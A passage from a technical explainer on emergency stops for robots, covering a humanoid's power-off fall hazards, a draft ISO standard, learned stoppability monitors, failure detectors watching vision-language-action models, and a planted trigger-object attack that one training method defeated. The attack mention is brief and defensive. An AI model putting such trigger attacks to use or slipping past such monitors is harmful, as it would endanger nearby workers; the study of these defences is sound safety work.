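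Voice is still useful for ordinary pauses, especially when a worker's hands are full. The detector can request a hold, so the arm keeps its grip. If the detector mistakes a remark about the next bus stop for a command, the worker loses a few seconds. The language model can handle requests that need interpretation, such as "wait until I've taped this box", as long as the worker can also stop the arm with a button wired to the drives.

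## Stopping a humanoid robot that falls without power

A Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, has a humanoid robot that greets and dances for customers. In March 2026, news outlets reported that the robot had kept dancing beside a table while its hands knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor, and that staff had struggled to stop it.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

Ngo (2026) reports in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* that an employee blamed the incident on someone accidentally starting a more vigorous dance mode. Haidilao denied that the robot was "malfunctioning or out of control", according to ThePrint. The company said a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table than usual, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying before breaking out in dance*. Both accounts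 can be true, because the robot may have followed its program correctly but in the wrong mode and too close to the table.

KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes three employees holding the robot while it kept marching in place. One of them was also using her phone, and Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, thinks she was looking for the controls in the robot's app. The staff eventually deactivated the robot, but the reports don't explain how. KTVU says it froze in the middle of a dance move. A robot that freezes upright probably still has power in its motors, so the command may have worked like a category 2 stop, although people were also holding the robot up.

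The American Bazaar tentatively identifies the robot as an AgiBot X2 and says it may have a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use. If it has no such switch, the phone was a poor substitute, because ISO's standard for emergency stops requires a single human action, whereas using a phone app means unlocking the phone, opening the app, waiting for a connection and finding the right control.

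Viewers asked why there was no red button on the robot's back. One employee grabbed the robot from behind, so she might have been able to press a button between its shoulders. A button on its chest would have been behind the swinging arms, which the staff had to duck to avoid. A wireless pendant on an employee's belt would have let her stop the robot from a distance.

If the robot has a kill switch, the problem was labelling or training. Anyone working near the robot, including people who never operate it, should be able to find the switch without instructions. Training also has to cover where the robot may perform, because a guest's request was enough to bring it within reach of a table.

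However, a switch that only cut the power could have made things worse, because the robot might have fallen onto the boiling broth that hot pot diners cook in at their tables. The employee said the only actual damage was some spilled sauce.

### What happens when the power goes off

A humanoid stays upright because its controller keeps measuring how far the body is leaning and adjusts the torque in the legs. Without motor torque, these corrections stop. For a robot with a mass of 80 kilograms whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases:

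80 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 630 J

A 10-kilogram weight dropped from 6.4 metres would hit the ground with the same energy as the falling robot. How fast the robot falls depends on its joints. If brakes lock them, it topples like a pole. A uniform pole 1.6 metres tall that starts with a lean of 5 degrees takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor, and its top lands at almost 7 metres per second. If the joints go limp, the knees fold and the body may drop almost freely, which takes about 0.4 seconds. In either case, someone standing next to the robot has little time to move away.

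A humanoid robot that loses power "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried in July 2026. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kilograms). Robot makers told the Journal that they knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously injured or killed, but few humanoids work near people so far.

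The three stop categories therefore have different results on a humanoid than on a fixed arm:

| Stop category | What a standing humanoid does | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls, unless something holds it up | Only the circuit that removes power |
| 1, ending upright | Stops walking, then falls when the power goes off | The balance controller until the power goes off |
| 1, ending in a stable posture | Sits or kneels, then stays there without power | The balance controller, sensors, motors and battery until it is down |
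| 2 | Stops walking and keeps balancing | The same parts, for as long as it stands |

A Category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the robot neither falls nor has to sit down. It suits a protective stop when someone walks past, but an emergency stop has to end with the power off. A robot standing under power can still move if its software fails, so nobody should approach it to free a trapped colleague. A humanoid's emergency stop therefore needs a final posture that is stable without power.

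### Getting down safely

Crouching or kneeling first shortens the remaining fall. If the 80-kilogram robot lowers its centre of mass by 0.6 metres before the power goes off, it has only 0.2 metres left to fall, which releases about 160 joules instead of 630. If it sits in a fully stable position, the remaining drop is close to zero. The descent requires almost everything that walking does, plus free space under and behind the robot.

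An emergency stop can make a humanoid robot fall. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes Digit, a humanoid that moves containers in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with it failed, Digit fell. A lost signal that stops a wheeled robot is usually just a nuisance. But if a humanoid of this design had one false stop every hour and a half, as in the earlier example of a poor radio link, it would fall about five times in an eight-hour shift.

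Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also begins when communication fails. During this stop, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over (heise online, *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). Agility told Automation World that the controller provides safety functions at performance level d (*Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, 2025). That rating doesn't establish how often Digit completes a stop without falling. Agility considered the measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

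The company wants to remove those barriers with Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026. Cameras and other sensors detect people, and the robot moves around them, stops or sits down. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* adds that Digit 5 can switch off its motors when it sits. If so, sitting down this way is the kind of category 1 stop that an emergency stop needs.

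The robot has to start sitting down well before a person comes within reach of a fall. If sitting down takes 2 seconds and a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 3.2 metres in that time. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall, so it has to start when the person is still about 5 metres away. In a warehouse aisle with blind corners, the sensors may not detect anyone at that distance.

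The public evidence for Digit 5 comes mostly from Agility. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The video shows that Digit 5 can do this at least once, but not how often it fails, or what happens when it is carrying a full load of 22.7 kilograms or standing on a wet floor. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, so a fall of 0.8 metres would release about 1,000 joules. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

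#### Collapsing inward

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot, 4NE1, that weighs about 80 kilograms. The company's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

An inward collapse releases the same 630 joules but concentrates them on a smaller area of floor, so it mainly protects people who are a step or two away. It works even with a dead battery if the legs fold inward by themselves when the motors lose torque, but a design that uses the motors to guide the fall needs power, working motors and a controller. A robot walking at 1 metre per second travels another 0.4 metres during a free drop of 0.8 metres, and one that is already leaning will probably land beside its feet. Reger's description is a company claim, and the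 article mentions no test of it.

#### Wheels and distance

Dexmate avoids most of the problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics low in the base. Co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". That is plausible when the robot is standing still, because it needs no power to stay upright.

A moving robot on wheels stays upright only if it doesn't brake too hard. If its centre of mass is 0.4 metres above the floor and 0.3 metres behind the front wheels, it starts to tip forward when it brakes harder than 9.81 × 0.3 / 0.4 ≈ 7.4 m/s². If it lifts a heavy box to a high shelf and its centre of mass rises to 0.8 metres, that limit falls to 3.7 m/s², so the designer has to limit the braking force or the driving speed when the arms are raised. A robot that balances on only two wheels still falls when it loses power.

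Keeping people at a distance protects them even if the robot's controller, motors and battery all fail. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 metres, so if it topples stiffly with its arms raised, it can hit someone about that far away. A circle with this radius covers 15 square metres. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complained to Bloomberg that customers can't put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" enclosure. Assuming he meant feet, 150 of these enclosures would take up almost 2,800 square metres.

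A keep-out zone without walls takes up floor space only where the robot is, but it requires sensors that detect people reliably. Agility is working on this with FORT Robotics, whose systems can use sensors mounted around the building as well as those on the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), which is promotional in tone, also describes a FORT pendant that lets a person stop a Digit 5 immediately. Sensors on the building can detect people round corners, which would help with the 5-metre distance, but the robot must slow down or sit if it loses its connection to them.

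### From which states can a humanoid stop?

A person can press an emergency stop button at any moment, including when the robot has one foot in the air or both arms inside a machine. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the safe-stoppable envelope as the set of states from which a humanoid can carry out its stop without falling or hitting something. This envelope corresponds to the recoverable set in the Simplex architecture, but engineers can't calculate it exactly for a humanoid because the robot has too many joints and its feet keep making and breaking contact with the floor.

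The researchers define the stoppability of a state x as a probability:

V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, started in state x, reaches the final posture within a time limit without any fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold α. Whether a state meets this threshold depends on the fallback controller, so a robot that learns a better way to stop has a larger envelope of stoppable states. In this work, the robot ends up standing upright with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default position. The motors stay on, so this is a category 2 stop. For an emergency stop, the robot would still need a way to sit down afterwards.

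#### How the monitor learns

A neural network estimates V(x) while the robot is working. The researchers train it on example states, each labeled with the outcome of a stop from that state. Trying these stops on a real robot would damage it, and putting it in mid-stride on demand is difficult. They therefore record states during normal work, load each one into a simulator and start the fallback controller there. Each simulated stop gives one label, safe or unsafe. With enough similar states, the network should learn how likely each outcome is.

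Most states during normal work are safe, so picking them evenly wastes many simulations. The researchers' method, PRISM, works in rounds:

1. Record three runs of the task, take states from them at even intervals and label them in the simulator.
2. Train the network and find out where its errors on a separate set of labelled states are largest.
3. Record three more runs, taking many states from those difficult parts and few from the rest.
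4. Label the new states, retrain the network on all the data and return to step 2.

#### What the experiments found

The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. It had to pick up an object from a cart on a conveyor, carry it to another area and put it down. For the real-world data, an augmented-reality headset showed a virtual workspace around the real robot, and the simulator checked for collisions, so the robot couldn't physically hit anything. The final real-world test used five runs that had not been used to train the network.

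| Test | Training data | States labelled | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM, 54 runs | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Even sampling, 30 runs | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation | Even sampling, 54 runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real robot | PRISM, 33 runs | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | Even sampling, 20 runs | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
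| Real robot | Even sampling, 33 runs | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

In simulation, PRISM came close to the best result with about 42% fewer labelled states. With roughly the same amount of data, it recognised almost 10 percentage points more of the unsafe states than sampling evenly did, but about 2 points fewer of the safe ones.

Changing the threshold has a similar effect, as another of the simulated experiments shows:

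| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.51 | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.53 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.55 | 96.8% | 89.1% |
| 0.57 | 98.9% | 81.5% |

Between 0.57 and 0.55, a loss of 2 points on the safe states brought a gain of almost 8 on the unsafe ones. Much of PRISM's advantage may therefore come from a more cautious monitor rather than from better training data. On the real robot, PRISM scored less than one point higher than even sampling with the same 33 runs, and it raised more false alarms. A comparison at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the advantage comes from caution.

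A lower threshold makes the monitor more cautious here, although by the definition of α it should make it less cautious. The network probably outputs a risk score instead of the chance of a safe stop. The scores also don't behave like probabilities. Sun and colleagues report that the outcome of a stop in this task hardly varies between attempts, so the true probabilities should be near 0 or 1, yet more than a third of the safe states have scores between 0.47 and 0.57. An engineer can still use the score to rank states by risk, but a score of 0.55 doesn't mean a 55% chance of a safe or unsafe stop.

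In the simulator, changing joint damping and motor strength barely affected the results, but raising the friction between feet and floor cut the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. Feet that normally slip a little while braking stuck instead, and the robot tipped over them. A rubber mat in a factory could have the same effect.

#### What the monitor can't yet do

In most of the unsafe cases in the experiments, the robot's legs stood still and its upper body hit something. Unsafe states were concentrated where the robot picked up or put down the object. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so it moved the arms to their default position even if the conveyor was in the way. A controller that first pulled the arms back could probably prevent many of these cases. The experiments provide much less evidence about stopping a robot that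 stumbles in mid-stride.

Sun and colleagues want the monitor to trigger a stop automatically when stoppability falls below the threshold. By then, the robot may already have left the envelope, in which case the stop is likely to fail. The Simplex rule avoids this by predicting whether the robot will still be able to stop at the next check. A cautious threshold adds some margin, but at 0.47 the monitor flags 38% of the safe states, so it would interrupt nearly every run. Between a quarter and a third of the sampled states were unsafe, and the robot had to pass through such states to do its job. The researchers leave connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic for future work, and also propose a second recovery controller that would bring the robot back into the envelope before it stops.

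The tests measured predictions, using states from a real robot but simulated stops. An error in the simulated floor or joints would therefore affect both the training and test labels. The tests also used only five real runs of a single task.

The researchers argue, unconvincingly, that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, one of the safety integrity levels in the standard IEC 61508. (Their text gives 99.73% for the most cautious setting, but their results table gives 99.38%.) For a safety function in frequent use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a robot entered one dangerous state per hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of them, the monitor would fail about once every 160 hours. The standard also covers how engineers develop the software and what happens when hardware fails, neither of which a test of prediction accuracy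 measures.

The monitor is more useful during design. Engineers can use it to find the parts of a task where a stop would go wrong, then change the task or the fallback controller before anyone works near the robot.

### A stop that needs the balance controller

A fixed arm's emergency stop can bypass all the software that moves the arm, but a humanoid's can't, because the robot needs a balance controller to sit down, and that controller is often learned as well. According to The Robot Report, the network that controlled Digit's whole body before Digit 5 had fewer than a million parameters and was trained entirely in simulation. Engineers can test such a network more thoroughly than a vision-language-action model, which is far larger, but they can't verify it the way they verify a stop circuit.

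The stop can at least be independent of the large model that chooses the robot's task. A safety controller receives the signal from the button or pendant, blocks further commands from the model and makes the balance controller sit the robot down. The stop still works if the model hangs or misinterprets the scene, but not if the balance controller fails.

A separate, simpler balance controller with its own processor and tilt sensor would reduce this dependence further. It would still share the legs, motors and battery, and it could help only if the robot was still able to recover its balance. Some manufacturers are instead integrating safety and control more closely. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told the Journal that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to exchange information often, and that Nvidia's new software lets them run together. More information could make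 stops gentler and better timed, but each shared layer of software adds another way for both systems to fail at once.

The remaining independence comes from a timer. The safety controller starts it when someone requests a stop, and it activates safe torque off if the balance controller hasn't finished in time. This works like the timer in the packing arm's safety relay, except that cutting the power can now injure someone. Suppose that the robot normally sits down within 2 seconds and the timer runs for 3:

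| After the stop request | What happens at 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| The robot sits down in 2 seconds | The power goes off, and the robot stays seated |
| The balance controller hangs, and the robot falls within a second | The power goes off, so the robot can't thrash about on the floor |
| The software ignores the request, and the robot keeps walking | The timer causes a fall, but nothing else would have stopped the robot |
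| The robot slips, catches itself and needs 3.5 seconds to sit | The timer causes a fall that would not otherwise have happened |
| A box behind the robot prevents it from sitting, and it stands still | The timer causes a fall while the robot is standing safely |

A longer timer prevents the fall after the slip, but it also lets a robot that ignores the request keep moving for longer. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, each extra second adds a metre to the distance people have to keep from it.

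The delay also has to suit a whole fleet. If 150 robots each make 10 controlled stops a day and one stop in 1,000 outlasts the delay, the timers cause about 45 falls a month. To reduce that to one a month, no more than one stop in 45,000 can outlast the delay. Engineers can find the slow cases by triggering stops at random moments during real tasks. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends this kind of test for industrial robots in general, comparing what the robot does with a plan approved in advance.

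A single fixed delay before cutting power is probably too crude, because a robot that is still walking after a stop request needs to be stopped much more urgently than one that is standing still or halfway into a crouch. The safety controller could use its own tilt and joint sensors to tell these cases apart. It would cut power after perhaps 1 second if the robot hadn't begun to slow down, and allow up to 5 seconds while the robot was clearly descending. The upper limit must stay fixed, or a faulty sensor could postpone the power cut forever. Engineers would also have to verify the extra sensors.

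People still have to stay out of the area where the robot could fall, because a dead battery can make it fall before any timer expires. The workplace also needs a way to lift the robot off someone. Cutting the power makes its limbs go limp, but a 129-kilogram Digit 5 would still be lying on the person.

### The draft standard ISO 25785-1

No published ISO safety standard covers the industrial use of humanoid robots that fall without power. According to the original proposal for such a standard, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't address robots in industrial settings. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes those that have to balance.

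The committee draft of the new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that this avoids having to define "humanoid", a term on which the industry can't agree. She named falls after a loss of power among the new hazards that the standard has to address.

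The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It doesn't cover robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control, or the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A planned second part will cover installing the robots in a particular workplace.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it by February 2026. In June 2026 the project was at stage 30.20, when committee members comment on a draft. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, the draft next goes out for wider comment and voting across ISO, and then for final approval. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European version, prEN ISO 25785-1.

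Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1 and plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, several months before the standard is due. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will already apply by then, so the company will have to justify how it stops the robot there without a dedicated standard. ISO 25785-1 would not cover the restaurant in Cupertino even after publication, because the restaurant's customers are members of the public.

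## Learned failure detectors and models trained to stop

Light curtains, timers and stop buttons act without understanding what the machine is doing. A light curtain at the packing station trips for a carton sliding through as well as for a worker reaching in. A humanoid's power timer runs out after three seconds whether the robot has fallen over or is halfway into a crouch. As a result, some stops are unnecessary and others come at a bad time.

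A learned model has some of the missing information. It may recognise that the object in the light curtain is a carton, that the gripper is holding a full bottle, or that the task is going wrong even though every command arrives on time. Researchers have tried to use this information by training a vision-language-action model (VLA) to stop itself, and by building separate detectors that monitor the VLA.

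### Training a model to hold still

Developers can retrain a robot's model to suppress a task it has learned, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack or turning on a stove, and they usually test the result from the start of the task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let the original model begin the task in simulation and then gave control to the retrained one. Some retrained models that left the stove off when they started the task themselves switched it on in nearly every run when they took over early and in every run when they took over midway. Others never put the bottle on the rack but dropped it.

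Their own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), starts from recorded demonstrations of the prohibited task. It keeps the images and the instruction at every moment of the recording, but replaces the demonstrated movements with a hold. The six values that move the arm request no movement, and the gripper repeats its first command throughout the chunk of eight actions, so a closed gripper stays closed. The researchers then train the model on these altered demonstrations together with unaltered demonstrations of permitted tasks, and minimise:

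total error = error on the holds + error on the permitted tasks

Each error is the average absolute difference between the model's actions and the target actions. Without the second term, the model still held the object but failed every permitted task.

Liu and colleagues used a version of OpenVLA and tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household jobs for robot arms. They measured how often the model completed the prohibited task after a takeover, how often something fell or another physical incident occurred, and how often the commands reached the controller's limits, which suggests extreme movements.

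| Training | Prohibited task completed | Physical incidents | Runs with commands at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| To imitate the prohibited task badly | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100% |
| To scramble the model's internal response to the task | 50.6% | 14.4% | 0% |
| To return to the starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

In the two groups of tasks with a full breakdown, success on permitted tasks fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9% and from 94.2% to 93.1%. The held object had moved an average of 3.1 centimetres by the end of a run, compared with 27.6 for the next best method, and the gripper was still touching it in 97.3% of runs. SAFI also worked against a planted attack, in which a particular object in the scene makes the model pursue an attacker's goal. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs before the training and in none afterwards,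 though one other method did equally well.

The absence of incidents depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. Before training, they ran a scripted hold from each possible takeover point and kept only tasks in which holding prevented completion and caused no incident. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to hold where holding is safe. Liu and colleagues write that an unstable object or an ongoing physical interaction may call for controlled movement instead, such as putting the object down or withdrawing.

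SAFI also doesn't give anyone a way to stop the robot. The model holds when it recognises the prohibited task, so SAFI doesn't protect a worker who is in danger during a permitted task. A hung model can't output a hold either. The evidence so far comes from one type of VLA, with one training run per setting and no tests on a physical robot. Even 300 independent runs without a dropped object would show, with 95% confidence, only that the drop rate is below about 1%.

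### Detectors that watch the model

A separate detector can watch for failures in any task. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads a VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it converts them into actions. When the researchers plotted these features, failing runs of different tasks fell in the same region, so they trained a small network of one or two layers to turn the features into a failure score. The network learns from successful and failed runs labelled only by outcome, and it adds less than a millisecond to each inference.

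Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The better of SAFE's two versions averaged 0.78 on simulated tasks that were not in its training data, and the best competing method averaged 0.74. The results ranged from 0.73 for OpenVLA to 0.85 for a version of π0. A score of 0.78 means that if one successful run is paired with one failed run, the detector rates the successful run as more likely to fail in over a fifth of pairs. On a real arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. One alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper, and another came after the VLA had frozen. The second alarm is valuable because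 a watchdog timer would have missed the freeze.

Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, presents SafeContract, a monitor that needs no access to the model. It examines only the stream of actions, which takes about 13 microseconds per step. Gupta tested it in simulation on three learned controllers that generate movements differently. VQ-BeT picks from a learned list of discrete movements, ACT outputs chunks, and Diffusion Policy refines a movement in several passes. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones:

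| What the monitor measures | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk, or how abruptly the acceleration changes | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| How often commands exceed a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How often the robot stalls | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Frequent reversals, a sign that the controller is switching back and forth between actions, indicated failure in all three controllers. Jerk was a good indicator only for VQ-BeT, probably because jumps between entries in its list of actions make the motion rough when it is failing. Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps, so its motion does not become jerky when it fails. An engineer who changes the controller may therefore have to change the monitor too.

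Gupta acknowledges that the task may explain part of the difference, because ACT controlled two arms with 14 joints in total while the other two controllers pushed a block across a flat surface. OpenVLA and π0 were not tested. Each measurement covers a complete run, including whatever the robot did after it had failed, so an AUROC of 0.93 gives little indication of how early a warning would come.

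Gupta concludes that engineers shouldn't rely on speed violations to predict failure, and the numbers support this. But a speed limit still keeps the stopping distance short and any impact light, and an arm that reaches quickly and without hesitating for the wrong carton needs it as much as any other arm.

SAFE and SafeContract predict whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will hurt someone. The packing arm can miss a carton without endangering anyone. If it hits a worker's hand but still packs the carton, both detectors would count the run as a success. They could prevent a lot of breakage and wasted time, but a designer can't rely on them to protect people without separate tests on dangerous situations.

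### Good scores and constant alarms

A detector with a high AUROC can also raise false alarms when nothing is wrong. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the internal features of OpenVLA. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's successes from 57 runs in 100 to 17. Within the failed runs, the best probe separated the last steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972, but this score doesn't measure how often the probe would raise an alarm during a successful run.

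The researchers then set a warning threshold and ran the VLA on undisturbed images. The same probe issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. The warnings were short and covered only 2.63% of the steps, but an arm that stopped for each one would stop about three times per task.

Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails on undisturbed images as well. Other features of the study make the probe look better than it is. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they used the same runs to set the threshold and count warnings. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

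The main reason for frequent false alarms is that safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a detector checks the packing arm twice a second, or 57,600 times in an eight-hour shift, and ten of those checks fall in moments of real danger. It catches 90% of the dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, which could give it an AUROC above 0.95:

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
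| Dangerous moments | 10 | 9 |
| Safe moments | 57,590 | 576 |

One alarm in 65 is real. If each false alarm causes a three-second hold, the arm loses almost half an hour per shift. If a person has to reset the arm each time, somebody will switch the detector off. To keep false alarms to one per shift, the detector could flag at most one safe moment in 57,590. The AUROC hardly reflects performance at a threshold that strict, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would stop the arm constantly.

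A designer can instead choose the false-alarm rate first. SAFE does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of earlier successful runs to set a threshold that no more than a chosen share of new successful runs should cross. With a share of 5% and one carton a minute, the packing arm would have up to 24 false stops in a shift. Reducing this to one requires a share of about 0.2%, and calibrating for that takes at least 480 or so successful runs. The lower share also raises the threshold, so the detector misses more failures.

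The method also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. SAFE is calibrated on familiar tasks and then used on unfamiliar ones, where the guaranteed false-alarm rate may not hold. A new building, different lighting or an updated VLA can also break this assumption, so the designer has to keep counting false alarms after installation.

### When the classifier is slow

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could identify whether the object beside the packing arm is a carton or a person. The arm could then pass close to a carton and keep farther away from a person. But the model may take half a second to answer, and a worker can reach in during that time, after the camera has captured an image of only a carton.

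One simple policy is to treat every object as a person. This is safe, but a carton left in the wrong place then blocks the arm until somebody removes it. Another is to use the classifier's latest output until a new one arrives. If the classifier hangs, the arm can then pass close to a hand because the last output, from ten seconds ago, was "carton".

A better design makes the keep-away distance depend on both the answer and its age. Let p be the assumed probability that the object is a person. A classification as a carton lowers p to 0.1, and p then rises back toward 1 as the image gets older. With invented settings of 50 millimetres for a certain carton and 300 for a certain person:

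p = 1 − 0.9 × e^(−age / 1 s)

distance = 50 mm + p × 250 mm

| Age of the image | p | Keep-away distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 | 75 mm |
| 0.5 s | 0.45 | 164 mm |
| 1 s | 0.67 | 217 mm |
| 2 s | 0.88 | 270 mm |
| 5 s | 0.99 | 298 mm |

If each classification takes half a second and the next starts immediately, the age of the last image varies between 0.5 and 1 second, so the distance varies between 164 and 217 millimetres. The arm can pass a carton 230 millimetres from its path. If the classifier hangs, the distance exceeds 230 millimetres when the last image is about 1.2 seconds old, and the arm stops. The formula also works as a deadline watchdog on the classifier.

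For this to be safe, the program must count the image's age from the moment of capture. If it starts counting when the answer arrives, it would use 75 millimetres for an image already half a second old. It must also treat an unreadable answer as no answer, never as "carton". If the tracked object suddenly jumps or changes size, p must return to 1, because a hand may have replaced the carton.

The value p drifts toward also matters. If p drifted toward 0.7 instead of 1, the distance would shrink from 300 to 225 millimetres after the classifier had recognised a person, just because no newer image had arrived.

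Even with these precautions, the classifier is too slow to protect someone who reaches toward the arm quickly. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 0.8 metres during one classification. The arm still needs a fast distance sensor and an allowance, beyond the figures in the table, for its own reaction and stopping distance.

### What to do after an alarm

A detector is only useful if the robot can respond sensibly to its alarm. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system with four fallbacks in a fixed order. Its authors work for the Chinese company Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology.

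In normal operation, a VLA and other software propose up to 16 movement sequences. A learned world model ranks them by predicting, up to two seconds ahead, how far each would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision. Eight fixed checks then reject any sequence that would, for example, hit a known obstacle, exceed a joint limit or leave the robot unable to brake in time. The braking check is essentially the Simplex switching rule. The system uses the learned ranking only to choose among the sequences that pass all eight checks.

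Zhong and colleagues tested the parts separately in 600 simulated runs each:

| Configuration | Task success | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed movements without checks | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With the fixed checks | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With the learned ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The fixed checks prevented most of the collisions, and the ranking made the robot less likely to get stuck. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in success between the last two rows could be due to chance. The robot still collided in 3% of runs, which shows that the fixed checks have limits. They guarantee that the robot obeys them, but not that its map of its surroundings is correct or that a person won't step into its path afterwards.

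On a small robot computer, the checks took 14 milliseconds and a full decision typically took 590. The checks therefore run in every control period, and the robot uses the ranking once it is ready. If the ranking is too old, the robot continues with only the checks, which makes it work less well but leaves the limits on its movements unchanged.

If no sequence passes, the robot goes through the fallbacks:

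| Order | Fallback | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop, with a braking movement that engineers have verified in advance | Some machines have no safe way to stop |
| 2 | Reverse to the last position from which a permitted movement existed | Someone may have stepped into the path behind the robot |
| 3 | Replan, with more and shorter proposals | The robot starts moving again without a person's approval |
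| 4 | Ask a person to take over remotely | The person may need minutes to respond |

Stopping first makes sense for a wheeled robot or a fixed arm, because the robot then has time to work out what to do next. *ActFovea* may instead reverse slightly before it holds. Stopping first may be wrong for a humanoid, which has to recover before it stops if it is in a state that Sun and colleagues' monitor flags as unsafe to stop from.

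The second and third steps also depend on knowing why the robot stopped. If it stopped only because the proposals were poor, replanning is harmless, but if a worker pressed the emergency stop, the robot must not reverse or replan until someone resets it by hand. These fallbacks therefore belong in the robot's ordinary control software, and the emergency stop has to override all four.

### How much the two computers should share

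The more a stop depends on the situation, the more information the part of the robot that triggers it needs. This supports the call by Nvidia's Amit Goel for a humanoid's safety computer and task computer to exchange data frequently. A safety computer that receives data on what the gripper is holding, and how much it weighs, could brake the arm gently when it is carrying hot oil. With data on the positions of the feet, it could delay the stop briefly until both feet are on the ground.

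Anything the two computers share, such as a camera or a chip, can fail for both. If both use the same pretrained vision model, both can miss the same hand. As with redundant circuits, a second computer adds little protection when β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, is high.

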